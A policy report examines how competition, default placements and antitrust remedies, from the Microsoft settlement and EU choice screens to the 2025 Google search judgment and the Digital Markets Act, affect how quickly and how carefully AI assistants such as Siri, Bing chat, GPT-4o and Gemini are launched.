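In June 2024, Apple announced a rebuilt Siri that would understand what was on the screen, draw on a person's messages and email, and carry out tasks in apps. Apple advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025, it said they would take longer than expected and that it hoped to release them in the coming year. It presented the rebuilt Siri again in June 2026. Apple decided to withhold the assistant from iPhones in the European Union for separate reasons.

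Apple delayed the Siri features mostly because they didn't work reliably. In March 2025, a Siri manager told staff that they worked properly only between two thirds and 80 percent of the time, according to Bloomberg. An assistant that gets each of three steps right 80 percent of the time will complete the whole task only about half the time. In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that the company had built a working version but that its design couldn't reach the quality customers expected. Apple started again with a different design and later turned to Google's Gemini for the underlying model.

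Apple could have released the weaker version with a warning, as Google did with Bard. But Apple had more to lose than Google, because an assistant with access to private messages can do more damage than a website that answers questions. Apple also sells expensive phones partly on a reputation for reliability and privacy. Fear for that reputation affected Apple's decision to hold back a faulty product, but it doesn't explain why the product was faulty.

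The iPhone's side button still opened Siri while Apple's own improvements to the assistant were delayed. In December 2024, Apple let Siri pass difficult questions to ChatGPT. Few companies can use a competitor's product to cover a delay in this way. iPhone owners got some of the benefits of a better assistant, and Apple kept control of how they reached it.

The delay still led customers to sue Apple for advertising features that didn't exist, and the company withdrew an advertisement. Apple may have hurried the announcement even though it didn't hurry the release. By June 2024, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had all shown new assistants, and investors wanted to know Apple's plans. A company with a secure distribution channel can respond to that kind of pressure by promising features before it knows when they will be ready.

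### Challengers and channel owners

The table gives the verdicts on the launches that critics have called hurried or poorly tested.

| Launch | Company's position | Rushed by competition? | Because of placement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat, February 2023 | Challenger in search, owner of Windows | Plausible | Plausible |
| Bard, February 2023 | Owner of the leading search page | Plausible | Plausible |
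| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Challenger | Shown | Not shown |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Channel owner | Not shown | Not shown |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Challenger | Plausible | Not shown |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Challenger | Not shown | Not shown |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Challenger | Plausible | Not shown |

This report treats OpenAI as a challenger, even though ChatGPT was the most popular assistant throughout. Most of the stronger evidence of haste comes from OpenAI's launches, and the two long waits were at Microsoft and Apple. This is roughly what the theory of launch timing predicts.

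Microsoft offers the most useful comparison because it behaved differently in two markets. It released Bing chat, which its partner considered unready, in search, where it was far behind, but withdrew Recall from Windows, which it controlled. The same chief executive was in charge both times. But the decisions were 16 months apart, and in between Microsoft had seen what happened with Bing chat and come under investigation for its security. Recall also threatened people's privacy more directly. Any of these could account for the difference.

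Google fits the pattern less well. It had the most secure position in search and still hurried to answer ChatGPT, probably because it feared that people would stop using search pages. Default placement offers little protection against a product that could make the access point less important. Google still protected its main channel by launching Bard on a separate site and taking another year to show AI answers to everyone who used its search page.

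Microsoft and Apple, the channel owners that waited, hadn't planned to. Both had announced dates or seasons for their features and backed out after something went wrong. Having a secure channel let them change their minds with little harm to themselves, but it didn't make them test enough before committing to a launch. OpenAI had no such channel and still delayed two Astra models in 2026. The severity of the known risk and how public the last failure had been seem to have mattered at least as much as who controlled distribution.

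Differences in secrecy may also make OpenAI look worse than its competitors. Its employees have talked to reporters repeatedly, and many have left for rivals. Much less is known about decisions inside Google or Apple. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing the safety report it had promised governments for its major models. Google may still have run the tests, but without the report outsiders can't tell whether it hurried.

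### How much a few cases can prove

The GPT-4o launch shows that competition can shorten safety testing. People involved in the launch described how it happened, from the choice of date to the refused request, so the conclusion doesn't depend on comparing many launches. One launch can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more to companies without a distribution channel.

The cases are also a poor sample, because reporters investigate launches that fail or that follow a dramatic memo. They would probably never learn of a two-day testing window if the launch went smoothly, or of a month's delay to a product that hadn't been announced. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Fortune all relied on anonymous sources for GPT-4o, and some of these may be the same people, so the accounts may not be independent.

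Timing alone proves very little. Suppose a company has three rivals, and each releases an important model every two months. If the company picked its launch dates at random, about three in four would fall within 23 days after a rival's release, the gap between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Only about one in 20 would fall on the day before a rival's release, as GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's launch date would therefore be suspicious even without the leaks, unlike GPT-5.2's.

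There is even less evidence about placement. Bing chat is the only launch here in which the company openly asked people to change their defaults in return for the assistant, but the sources don't connect that request to the choice of launch date.

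## What did the first remedies on bundling and defaults change?

The first remedies gave device makers and users more freedom to choose rival products, but Europe's choice screens reduced Microsoft's and Google's market shares by only a percentage point or two. Google lost around ten points in Russia and Turkey, where it faced a determined rival, Yandex. There is little evidence that these remedies made anyone launch a product earlier or later, although one rule in the American settlement with Microsoft gave rivals time to prepare for each new version of Windows.

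### The American settlement with Microsoft

The case over Microsoft's treatment of Netscape ended in a settlement, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia turned into a binding judgment in November 2002. Much of the judgment dealt with PC makers, who were allowed to put icons for a rival's browser on the desktop, make that browser the default and have it start automatically wherever Microsoft's own browser would have done so. They could also hide Internet Explorer. Windows could not change the PC maker's arrangement of icons for 14 days after a buyer first switched on the computer. After that, it could change the arrangement automatically only if the buyer agreed.

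The judgment also limited the rewards and threats that Microsoft had used on companies such as Compaq and IBM. Microsoft had to charge its 20 largest PC makers according to a common price list. It could no longer punish a PC maker for promoting a rival or reward companies for carrying its software exclusively.

These terms let PC makers remove the icons for Internet Explorer, but they didn't require Microsoft to take the program itself out of Windows. Any bugs in its code therefore remained.

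The judgment also addressed the tactic that had delayed Netscape's Windows 95 browser. Microsoft had to disclose the interfaces through which its own browser and similar programs worked with Windows. For a new version of Windows, it had to do this in a "Timely Manner", which the judgment defined as "at the time Microsoft first releases a beta test version". A beta is an unfinished version that outsiders can try, and it counted only if Microsoft offered it to subscribers of its developer network or distributed at least 150,000 copies.

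If Microsoft releases such a beta six months before the finished version of Windows, a rival that needs four months to adapt and test its browser can be ready two months before Windows goes on sale. In 1995, Netscape got the interface it needed about two months after Windows 95 went on sale, so a browser needing the same four months of work would have come out about six months after Windows.

The rule didn't guarantee any particular number of days. Microsoft could shorten the notice by delaying its first large beta, or by keeping early betas below 150,000 copies and away from the developer network. The rule therefore created a small incentive to do less public testing, although Microsoft would have received less feedback from outside testers. There is no evidence that Microsoft responded this way. Rivals could also expect less notice when Microsoft released a new browser separately from Windows,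 because the deadline was then the last major beta instead of the first.

Under another clause, the rules on hiding programs and changing defaults covered a Microsoft program in a new version of Windows only if the program existed seven months before that version's last beta. Microsoft therefore didn't have to redesign Windows at the last minute, but a program it added late could escape the rules until the next version.

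### Did the settlement work?

In August 2007, with most of the terms due to expire that November, the US Department of Justice told the court that the judgment had protected the development of browsers, media players and messaging software and so given people more choice (*Justice Department Tells Court that Microsoft Settlement Promotes Competition and Consumer Choice*). Microsoft told the court that its shares in browsers, e-mail and media players were declining, as eWeek reported in *Microsoft Still a Monopoly, 7 State Attorneys Say*.

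California, five other states and the District of Columbia were less satisfied, and warned that the terms about to expire were the main constraint on Microsoft's market power. Microsoft replied that the judgments had never aimed to reduce its market share, according to BetaNews' *Justice Dept. Says Microsoft is Behaving, California Disagrees* (2007). That fairly answers the complaint that Windows was still dominant, but it also weakens Microsoft's declining browser share as evidence that the settlement had worked.

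Internet Explorer lost ground to Firefox during the long wait for version 7. PC makers' new freedom may have helped Firefox, but the lack of competition from Microsoft also helped. The settlement came too late for Netscape, whose share had fallen from over 70 percent to under 1 percent within a few years, as Vasquez Duque notes.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia later granted part of the states' request to extend the terms. The judgment expired in May 2011, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Microsoft Consent Decree Expires* (2011).

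A committee of three software experts, with an office at Microsoft and access to its source code, checked whether the company was complying with the judgment. In 2007 the committee was testing the final versions of Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7, according to the US Department of Justice. The tests covered compliance rather than safety. Under the judgment, the experts could report a violation but could not stop a release.

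### Europe's browser choice screen

European authorities relied on users, rather than PC makers, to choose a browser. In December 2009, Microsoft promised to show a browser choice screen in Europe for five years, and the European Commission made the promise legally binding. From March 2010, Windows users whose default was Internet Explorer saw a list of browsers they could install alongside it or in its place.

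By November 2010, people had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen, and the Commission called it very successful. But downloads are a poor measure of its effect, because many of those people would have downloaded another browser anyway, and some may have tried one and gone back to Internet Explorer.

Internet Explorer was losing users in other rich countries too. *Active Choice vs. Inertia?* (Vasquez Duque, 2022) used those countries as a comparison and estimated that the choice screen reduced the browser's share by only about 1.4 to 2 percent. A later analysis by Vasquez Duque, using a wider group of countries and a different statistical method, estimated a reduction of 2.1 percent after a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.6.

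From May 2011 to July 2012, Microsoft failed to include the browser choice screen with Service Pack 1, an update to Windows 7, so about 15 million people in the EU didn't see it. In December 2011, while the screen was missing, Microsoft told the Commission in a compliance report that it was there, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft investigated for possible non compliance with browser commitments*.

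In March 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each person who missed the screen. The Commission had never fined a company for breaking this kind of commitment. Microsoft blamed a technical error and promised to improve its software development processes, according to *European Commission Fines Microsoft for Noncompliance with Browser Choice Commitments* (Zale, 2013).

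If Microsoft's explanation is right, its testing failed to catch the missing screen for 14 months. The omission hurt rival browsers, so Microsoft had little commercial reason to look for it. Nothing suggests that competition had led Microsoft to hurry the update. But a remedy that adds a feature also adds something to test, and the company that has to build the feature may not want it to work.

### Europe's Android decision

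In July 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over the contracts that secured places for its search engine and browser on Android phones. Google then changed its European licences. From October, phone makers could license the Play Store without Google Search or Chrome, but they had to pay a fee.

Google also offered to pay phone makers for preinstalling Chrome and to share search revenue with those that promoted its products. These payments could offset the new licence fee. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (2025), Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found no significant change in Google's share after the new licences came in. They suspect the payments gave phone makers enough reason to carry on as before.

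Google introduced choice screens as well, under an agreement with the Commission. There were three versions:

- From April 2019, people who opened the Play Store after an update could install extra search and browser apps. Installing one didn't make it the default.
- From March 2020, buyers of new Android phones had to pick one of four search engines during setup. Their choice became the default in Chrome and in the search box on the home screen. Google always had one of the four places, and rivals had to bid for the other three.
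- From September 2021, rivals could appear free of charge. The screen listed up to 12 search engines, with the five most popular in each country at the top.

In the auction, each rival bid the amount it would pay Google each time a user chose it. The three highest bidders in each country won places, and each paid the fourth-highest bid. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 buyers would choose a search engine that earns €3 from each new user, while only 10 would choose another that earns €6. The less popular search engine can afford the higher bid because it earns more per user and pays only when chosen. The economist Michael Ostrovsky pointed out this flaw. In October 2020, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and three other search companies complained about the auction in an open letter.

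Dropping the auction made no significant difference to Google's share, according to Decarolis and colleagues. However, their data end only a few months after the change, and only people who bought a phone in that time saw the new screen.

Google's appeals lasted much longer than the auction. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the Commission's decision, but annulled the part about revenue shares that required exclusivity across a range of devices and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. DW's *Google must pay record €4.1 billion fine, top EU court rules* (2026) reports that Google had argued the EU was penalising innovation. In July 2026 the EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Google Android* (2026).

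The judges accepted that people tend to stay with preinstalled apps and that Google hadn't shown that its quality or users' preferences alone explained what people did. They ruled that the Commission didn't always have to work out what would have happened without the contracts. The ruling therefore establishes that the contracts were illegal, but not how many users Google won through them. It is legally separate from the Commission's order of the same month on Android and AI assistants (PPC Land, 2026).

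### Russia and Turkey

In April 2017, Russia's competition authority fined Google 438 million roubles, just over €7 million, and reached a settlement with it. Google agreed to let phone makers preinstall rival search engines and to stop requiring exclusivity for its apps. It also had to let Android users choose between Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. Existing users saw this choice after an update, and buyers of new phones saw it from August. Before the change, Chrome users who wanted another search engine had to find the option in the settings, according to a Yandex blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *Russia Google no longer forces its search on Android*.

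In September 2018, Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to let phone makers put a different search box on the home screen and set a different default. It also banned payments that would have undone this freedom, but it didn't require a choice screen.

Decarolis and colleagues compared these remedies with the European choice screen. They used figures from StatCounter, a company that tracks visits to more than two million websites and records which search engine sent each visitor. Their method, called difference in differences, uses countries without a remedy to estimate what would have happened anyway:

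effect = (change in Google's share with the remedy) − (change in Google's share elsewhere)

The table applies this formula to averages from a 2023 version of Decarolis and colleagues' paper. The averages cover mobile searches in the 18 months before and after each remedy. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Where | Google before | Google after | Change | Change in other European countries | Difference |
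|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area and UK | 98.50% | 98.19% | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Russia | 67.07% | 57.99% | −9.08 | +0.69 | −9.77 |
| Turkey | 96.82% | 86.54% | −10.28 | +0.41 | −10.69 |

The full model also accounts for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given month. In the published version, Decarolis and colleagues estimate that Google lost less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area (EEA) and more than 10 in Russia and Turkey. In the 2023 version, the estimated losses were less than 2 points in the EEA, about 7 in Russia and about 12 in Turkey. The estimates depend on the countries and years compared, but in every version the loss is much smaller in the EEA than in Russia or Turkey.

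### Why Google lost more in Russia

One difference is that the Russian remedy covered all Android users, while the European screen appeared only on new phones. In the 2023 version of their paper, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that if every Android user in the European Economic Area had seen the screen, Google's share among them would have fallen by about 3 points. That is larger than the actual effect, but much smaller than the fall in Russia.

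The rival's strength probably explains more. Yandex already handled about 31 percent of mobile searches in Russia, and it always appeared on the screen. In the European Economic Area, Bing and DuckDuckGo each had about 0.3 percent. Across the three remedies, rivals gained more on phones in places where more people already used them on desktops, seemingly because people choose a name they know. A search engine with an extra percentage point of desktop share gained about 0.4 points more on phones, although Bing was an exception.

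It is less clear whether the auction held European rivals back. The 2023 version predicted that Google would have lost about 3 points if its biggest rival in each country had always appeared on the screen. The later free screen guaranteed places to the most popular search engines, but Google's share didn't visibly fall. The prediction may have been wrong, or the free screen may have needed more time to reach people.

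Vasquez Duque objects to using Russia as evidence for choice screens. Google had to change its contracts there at the same time, so phone makers could preinstall Yandex regardless of what users picked on a choice screen. Some Russians may also have favoured Yandex as a national company. Decarolis and colleagues checked whether anti-American feeling rose as Google lost users and found no clear connection, but a long-standing loyalty to Yandex could still have affected what people chose on the screen.

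Yandex had only about 3 percent of mobile searches in Turkey before the remedy, so a rival can grow from a small share. A common explanation for its growth is that Huawei made Yandex the default on its phones. That would fit the desktop experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which changing the default led far more people to switch than asking them to choose did.

The Huawei deal can explain little of Google's loss in Turkey, however. Yandex announced the deal in May 2020, but the main Turkish estimate in the 2023 version uses data only up to February and already shows Google losing about 11 points. Yandex was also adding services in Turkey and negotiating with other phone makers. Turkey shows that a remedy can help a rival that is ready to invest, but it isn't a clean test of what happens when a default changes.

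### Launch dates and safety

Turkey also provides the clearest link between one of these remedies and new product launches. In November 2019 the authority decided that Google's revised contracts still didn't comply, and began fining it 0.05 percent of its Turkish turnover each day. According to Decarolis and colleagues, reports then circulated that Google would stop licensing new Android phones in Turkey. Phone makers would have had to either sell new models without the Play Store, Gmail or YouTube, or hold them back. The authority accepted another set of contracts from Google in January 2020.

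If phones had come out late, the cause would have been a contract dispute, not a need for more testing. The episode resembles Microsoft's threat to cancel Office for the Mac. A regulator that orders a change to distribution may therefore delay launches unintentionally.

There is little evidence on how the other remedies affected launch dates. Most of the wait for Internet Explorer 7 came while the American settlement was in force, but Microsoft's lack of rivals and its security work could explain the delay on their own. The choice screens covered browsers and search engines that people could already use, so they could change which product got a placement even when its developer had no new launch to speed up.

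The European effects were probably too small to change a launch decision anyway. In the invented example used earlier to calculate testing time, a placement was worth $2 billion. If waiting cost a company 2 percent of that, it would lose $40 million. Its first week of testing would reduce the expected cost of a failure by about $91 million, so skipping that week to avoid the loss wouldn't be worthwhile. If the company instead lost a tenth of the placement's value, which is closer to what happened in Russia and Turkey, it would lose $200 million. That would be enough for it to meet a deadline after only six weeks of testing.

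A strong remedy could therefore put more pressure on launch dates than a weak one. It could make an incumbent worry about losing its default and give a rival a reason to be ready when the position opened up. These cases can't test that properly, because none of them opened up a default for a product that companies were still rushing to finish, as they are with AI assistants.

The authorities designed these remedies to change which products PC and phone makers carried and which ones people chose, not to make products safer. The American judgment let Microsoft withhold details whose disclosure would compromise security systems such as antivirus software and encryption, but it didn't require anyone to test a new browser before releasing it.

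Only the American disclosure rule dealt directly with how much time rivals had before a release. A browser company that got the Windows interfaces months in advance could use the time to find faults, or it could add features without testing any more than before. The rule also did nothing to slow Microsoft down if it was in a hurry to release its own browser.

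## What does the US judgment against Google do to the timing of AI launches?

The judgment probably gives companies less reason to rush for any one contract, because a company loses less by missing a one-year placement than a five-year one. But it also gives rivals a chance to win each placement every year, which could cancel the whole benefit in the simple model of testing time. There is hardly any evidence from actual launches yet, because the one-year limit was due to take effect on February 3, 2026, and the first contracts signed under it have barely begun to expire.

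### What the judge ordered and what he refused

Judge Amit Mehta set out the remedies for Google's illegal search contracts in an opinion on September 2, 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia entered the final judgment on December 5. Its rules on contracts cover Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and Google's generative AI products, including the Gemini app. In the United States, Google may not:

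- license the Play Store or any other Google app only to partners that also take one of these products;
- pay a phone maker or carrier, or license an app to it, on condition that it doesn't carry a rival search engine, browser or AI product;
- make its payment for one placement depend on another placement, on the same device or any other;
- sign a placement contract that lasts more than a year.

The judgment defines a device as a single phone, tablet or computer, so two Galaxy S25s count as two devices. Samsung could accept payment from Google to make the side button open Gemini on one phone, and payment from OpenAI to make it open ChatGPT on another. Apple has the same freedom with Safari, Siri and Spotlight, the search tool built into its devices.

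Google wanted the rules to cover only conditions written into an agreement. Mehta barred the conditions even when no agreement contained them, because Google could get the same result by refusing to license the Play Store to a phone maker that left out Google Search. But he rejected the government's catch-all ban on "any exclusive contract", since an injunction has to specify what it forbids.

Google must also help companies that want to compete with it in search, if they meet security standards and show that they plan to invest. They get one copy of certain data about the web pages in Google's index, and at least two releases of data on what people search for and click. They can also buy Google's search results for five years. A company can use these results for up to 40 percent of its US queries in the first year, and the limit then falls. The judgment lasts six years, until February 2032,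 and a committee of five experts monitors Google's compliance.

The government had asked for much more. Picker's edited version of the September opinion gives Mehta's reasons for refusing:

- **Selling Chrome.** Google hadn't used Chrome to break the law, and the browser depends heavily on Google's own systems. Mehta also thought that Google owed too much of its success to quality to justify breaking it up.
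- **Choice screens.** Courts should avoid designing products, and the evidence didn't show that these screens increase competition.
- **A ban on payments.** Mehta accepted that a ban could open up the market. But he feared that phone makers and browser developers would either keep Google for nothing or accept less money from a worse search engine, which could mean dearer phones and fewer new features.

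### Why a search case covers assistants

No witness at the first trial, which began in September 2023, described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 did. AI made Mehta stricter about contracts, because he didn't want Google to repeat its search tactics with Gemini. It also made him more lenient about payments, because AI companies were attracting hundreds of billions of dollars and he hoped this would keep Google from outbidding a company with a better product. He said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition didn't recover.

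Google objected to the breadth of the AI rules in its *Brief in Support of Entry of Its Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). For example, it wanted to be able to license Google Maps or YouTube only to phone makers that also took Gemini. It argued that it had no market power in AI. Google estimated that in March 2025 people sent Gemini about 140 million queries a day, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT.

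Mehta replied that a remedy can cover products in which a company isn't dominant, if the company could use the same illegal methods to promote them. Google also said that Microsoft was tying its Copilot assistant to other products. Mehta found no evidence of this beyond a statement by Google's lawyer, and wrote that, in any case, the remedies weren't meant to keep Google level with its competitors.

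The judge narrowed the government's definition of an AI product, which would have covered AI features in Gmail and Google Photos. The contract rules apply only to AI products that have answering questions on a wide variety of topics as a main function. This clearly includes today's assistants but might not include a future one that mostly books travel and sends messages, although the judgment also covers the direct successors of Google Assistant and the Gemini app.

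Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, concluded that Mehta had mostly fitted the remedy to the violation, but found inconsistencies in how the September opinion ended the illegal agreements. The government had read that opinion as allowing Google looser terms with Apple and browser developers than with Android phone makers. At a hearing in October, Mehta said he had not intended this difference, and the December judgment gives Apple and browser developers the same device-by-device choice as Android phone makers.

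### The deals for Gemini and Siri

Google had already begun paying for Gemini's placement. Government lawyer David Dahlquist said in his opening statement at the remedies hearing that Google had agreed to pay Samsung "an enormous sum of money in a fixed monthly payment". Google would also pay bonuses when people activated Gemini, and a share of advertising revenue, according to BGR's *Google paid Samsung enormous sums to put Gemini AI on Galaxy S25*. Dahlquist, arguing the government's case, called this "the monopolist playbook at work", a description Google disputed.

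A monthly fee could affect launch timing differently from a share of revenue. If the fee starts only when Gemini is on the phones, each month of delay costs Samsung a known sum, no matter how few people would have used the assistant. Samsung would then have its own reason to want Gemini early, and might press Google to have it ready.

Rivals had also won some placements before the judgment. Motorola had agreed to preinstall an app from Perplexity, an AI search company, on its new phones. But the app would not be on the home screen, and users couldn't start it with a wake word. Google had its own promotional agreements with Motorola and Lenovo, and OpenAI had partnerships with Apple and the wireless carrier T-Mobile, among others. Because phone makers already carried rival assistants, this market is more open than mobile search had been. The judgment matters more for the best positions, such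 as the side button and the wake word.

The Siri arrangement differs from the Safari search deal because Apple planned to pay Google for the use of Gemini, whereas Google pays Apple for default placement in Safari. The judgment limits agreements in which Google requires or pays a partner to place or use its AI products. If Apple is buying a component that it can replace, the one-year limit may not apply. Google could not legally make its payments for the Safari default depend on Siri's use of Gemini.

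An agreement of that kind also creates little pressure to launch early. Siri stays on the iPhone whichever company supplies the model, and it stayed there while Apple postponed Siri's new features. Google could lose the contract if Gemini wasn't ready when Apple needed it, but Apple has a reason to tolerate a short delay because it would otherwise have to adapt Siri to another model.

### Five one-year prizes instead of one long one

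Google proposed multi-year contracts that partners could leave annually without a fee. The government replied that Google could still discourage them from leaving, for example by raising its payments each year. Judge Mehta instead limited the contracts to one year. Partners had usually renewed their old contracts without seriously considering anyone else. The US District Court for the District of Columbia said a one-year limit would let rivals know when a contract was ending and prepare a bid. A company still building an assistant would need to have it ready by then to compete for that contract.

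The testing-time formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. In the earlier example of a mild contest, a placement is worth $2 billion and each week of waiting brings a 1 percent chance of losing it. Suppose that placement is a five-year contract, and five contracts worth $400 million each replace it. The company then has a fifth as much to lose at each date, which adds (1/k) · ln 5 weeks of testing, or about eight weeks when k, the rate at which testing reduces risk, is 0.2.

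| Contract | Value at stake | Weekly chance of loss | Testing time | Chance of failure at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $2bn | 1% | 8.0 weeks | 10% |
| One year | $400m | 1% | 16.1 weeks | 2% |
| One year, twice the risk of loss | $400m | 2% | 12.6 weeks | 4% |
| One year, five times the risk of loss | $400m | 5% | 8.0 weeks | 10% |
| One year, with lasting effects | $1.2bn | 1% | 10.6 weeks | 6% |

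If yearly bidding makes the company five times as likely to lose the placement in any week, the gain disappears. Mehta wanted more bidding, but the more rivals the one-year limit brings in, the less it relieves the pressure to launch.

The last row allows for users who stay with the first assistant they get. Losing the first contract then also costs the company half the value of the next four years, so the amount at stake falls only from $2 billion to $1.2 billion. Assistants that store a long history of conversations could keep users in this way. Annual contracts do little to help rivals win people who have already settled on an assistant.

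Shorter contracts can also make a failure more expensive. A phone maker unhappy with an assistant can drop it within a year instead of waiting up to five. If a serious failure cost the developer next year's $400 million contract as well as the $1 billion in the example, the developer would test for about 1.7 weeks longer.

These calculations assume that the risk of losing the placement is the same every week. In practice, most of the risk may fall on the date when the phone maker chooses an assistant for the coming year. If missing that date means losing the whole contract, a five-year contract is valuable enough to make launching worthwhile for the company even with no testing. With a one-year contract, launching becomes worthwhile after only about a week of testing, when the chance of failure is still 40 percent.

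The limit helps more if the phone maker will accept a late assistant and add it in an update. In the earlier deadline example, the company lost a tenth of the placement's value if it missed the date, and it needed at least 4.6 weeks of testing to make meeting the deadline worthwhile. With a one-year contract, it would need at least 12.6 weeks. If it had less time than that, it would do better to deliver the assistant late.

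Renewing a contract doesn't always require a launch, since the current assistant is already on the phones. Its developer might still rush out a new version to impress the phone maker before the renewal decision. If so, new versions should appear unusually often in the weeks before contracts end, and they should be tested for less time than versions released at other times.

### Limits on the effect

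The judgment restricts only Google. OpenAI could still offer Samsung a five-year exclusive contract for ChatGPT, and antitrust law doesn't automatically forbid such a deal, even for a dominant company. If Google expected that offer, losing the next one-year contract would mean losing the placement for five years. Google would then have as much at stake as before the judgment, and no extra reason to delay its AI launch.

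Google also has no yearly contract to win on most of its own channels. It can keep its search engine as the default in Chrome, because Mehta refused to stop it from favouring its own products. He also excluded laptops that run Google's ChromeOS.

Letting phone makers choose an assistant for each device could make a launch safer even if nobody tests for longer. Suppose Samsung gives a new assistant the side button on a tenth of its phones. If the placement's value and the loss from a failure both fall to a tenth, the formula gives the same testing time as before. But a fault would reach only a tenth as many people, and Samsung could learn about it before putting the assistant on the rest of its phones. Under the old search contracts, a phone maker that tried a rival on some models could lose money on the others.

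The data-sharing rules could bring launches forward for a different reason. An assistant needs a search index to give up-to-date answers, and building one takes years. Nick Turley, who leads the ChatGPT product, testified that OpenAI would want to rethink its strategy if it couldn't build an independent index within five years, according to PPC Land. A company that can buy Google's results in the meantime could launch sooner without testing any less. Current web results also make an assistant less likely to invent facts.

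But this help will come slowly. Google has up to six months to build the system for sharing the search and click data once the government has settled the privacy safeguards. The two sides are still arguing over the details. Google has told the trial court that the government's proposed measures go beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

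### What contracts from 2026 could show

Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) predicted that yearly renegotiation would give AI companies in particular a chance at important placements. A contract that Google signed on the day the judgment was due to take effect would have to end by February 2027. So in 2026 companies were mostly signing contracts under the new rules, and the first real test of the judgment is whether partners change assistants when those contracts run out.

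Google had also begun to use short contracts before Mehta required them. Its April 2025 search agreement with Samsung lasted six months. The one-year limit doesn't affect that deal, and a comparison of launches before and after the judgment could miss an effect that had already begun. Google may have chosen the six-month term to look reasonable in court, since it signed the agreement days before the remedies hearing.

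The committee that monitors Google is in the best position to find out whether a contract date affected when Google launched an assistant. It can interview staff and inspect any document they hold, including contracts and launch schedules. But it has no duty to check whether Google tested an assistant properly and no power to delay a release. Its reports to the government are confidential, so outsiders may never learn what it finds.

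### The appeal

Google gave notice of its appeal on January 16, 2026, and asked for the ruling to be put on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). In May it asked the appeals court to reverse the finding that it had broken the law. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reported that the judgment had already begun to change how the company operated by then. Google repeats its trial argument that partners such as Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the better search engine, and adds that it earned them the most money, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

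The federal government and the states want the finding upheld and the remedies strengthened. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argues that Mehta never determined whether a payment ban was necessary to restore competition, and that he wrongly put other concerns first. The states say that without a ban Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Apple, Samsung, Microsoft and OpenAI have also filed briefs.

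Both sides asked the court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. When the Department of Justice filed its brief on October 21, the court had not yet set a date.

If Google wins on liability, it could return to long contracts. Deadlines would then be rarer, but companies would have more to lose by missing one. A payment ban that covered assistants as well as search could increase or reduce the pressure to launch early. Mehta expected many partners to keep Google's search engine even without payment. If they did the same with Gemini, there would be little competition for placements and little reason to hurry, but if they turned to rivals, Google would be more likely to lose each placement and have more reason to launch early.

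A ban would also let Google keep more of what a placement earns. Suppose Google has to pay a phone maker $150 million for a placement worth $400 million. It then loses only $250 million by missing out. If it could win the same placement without paying, missing out would lose it the full $400 million, and by the formula it would test for about 2.4 fewer weeks.

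## How do European access rules affect when assistants launch?

European access rules can make a company launch an assistant later, because it must also give rivals access to the phone functions the assistant uses. Apple gives this as its reason for keeping its new Siri AI off iPhones in the European Union. The European Commission replies that the law never stopped Apple from launching. There is no public evidence that the delay has led Apple to test Siri AI more thoroughly. Europe's order on Android links access to safety more directly, by letting Google require rival assistants to pass a security check before they use the most sensitive functions.

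### What Article 6(7) requires

Under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper with an operating system must give other companies free access to the same hardware and software functions that its own products use. If Siri can read the screen or send a message through another app, a rival assistant must be able to do so too, with the user's consent. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, the gatekeeper may take measures to protect its system, but it must justify them and they must be strictly necessary and proportionate.

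The duty applies only to services that the Commission has designated. Apple's designated services are the App Store, the Safari browser and the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20 percent for repeated offences.

The Act has no waiting period for new products. It affects launch dates because a gatekeeper's assistant needs two things before it can lawfully launch:

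EU launch date = the later of (date the assistant is ready, date rivals' access is ready)

Suppose Apple finishes an assistant in week 20 but won't have access for rivals ready until week 32. It must then wait 12 weeks or launch without the functions that rivals can't yet use. If it had started work on the access earlier and had it ready in week 18, the rule would have caused no delay.

Apple could spend those 12 weeks testing. At the rate in the earlier testing-time example, that would cut a 10 percent chance of failure to about 1 percent. But Apple could instead move its testers to another product.

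The rule can also give a company that wants to release its assistant before the holidays a reason to rush the access it provides to rivals. A flaw in that access could expose people to every assistant that uses it.

### Siri AI on European iPhones

Apple presented Siri AI on June 8, 2026, and announced the same day that it would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) gave no date for a later launch. EU users would also miss it on the Apple Watch, where it requires a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Lefebvre (2026) explained in *Siri AI en Europe* that they would get it on Macs and Apple's Vision headset, whose operating systems the gatekeeper rules do not cover.

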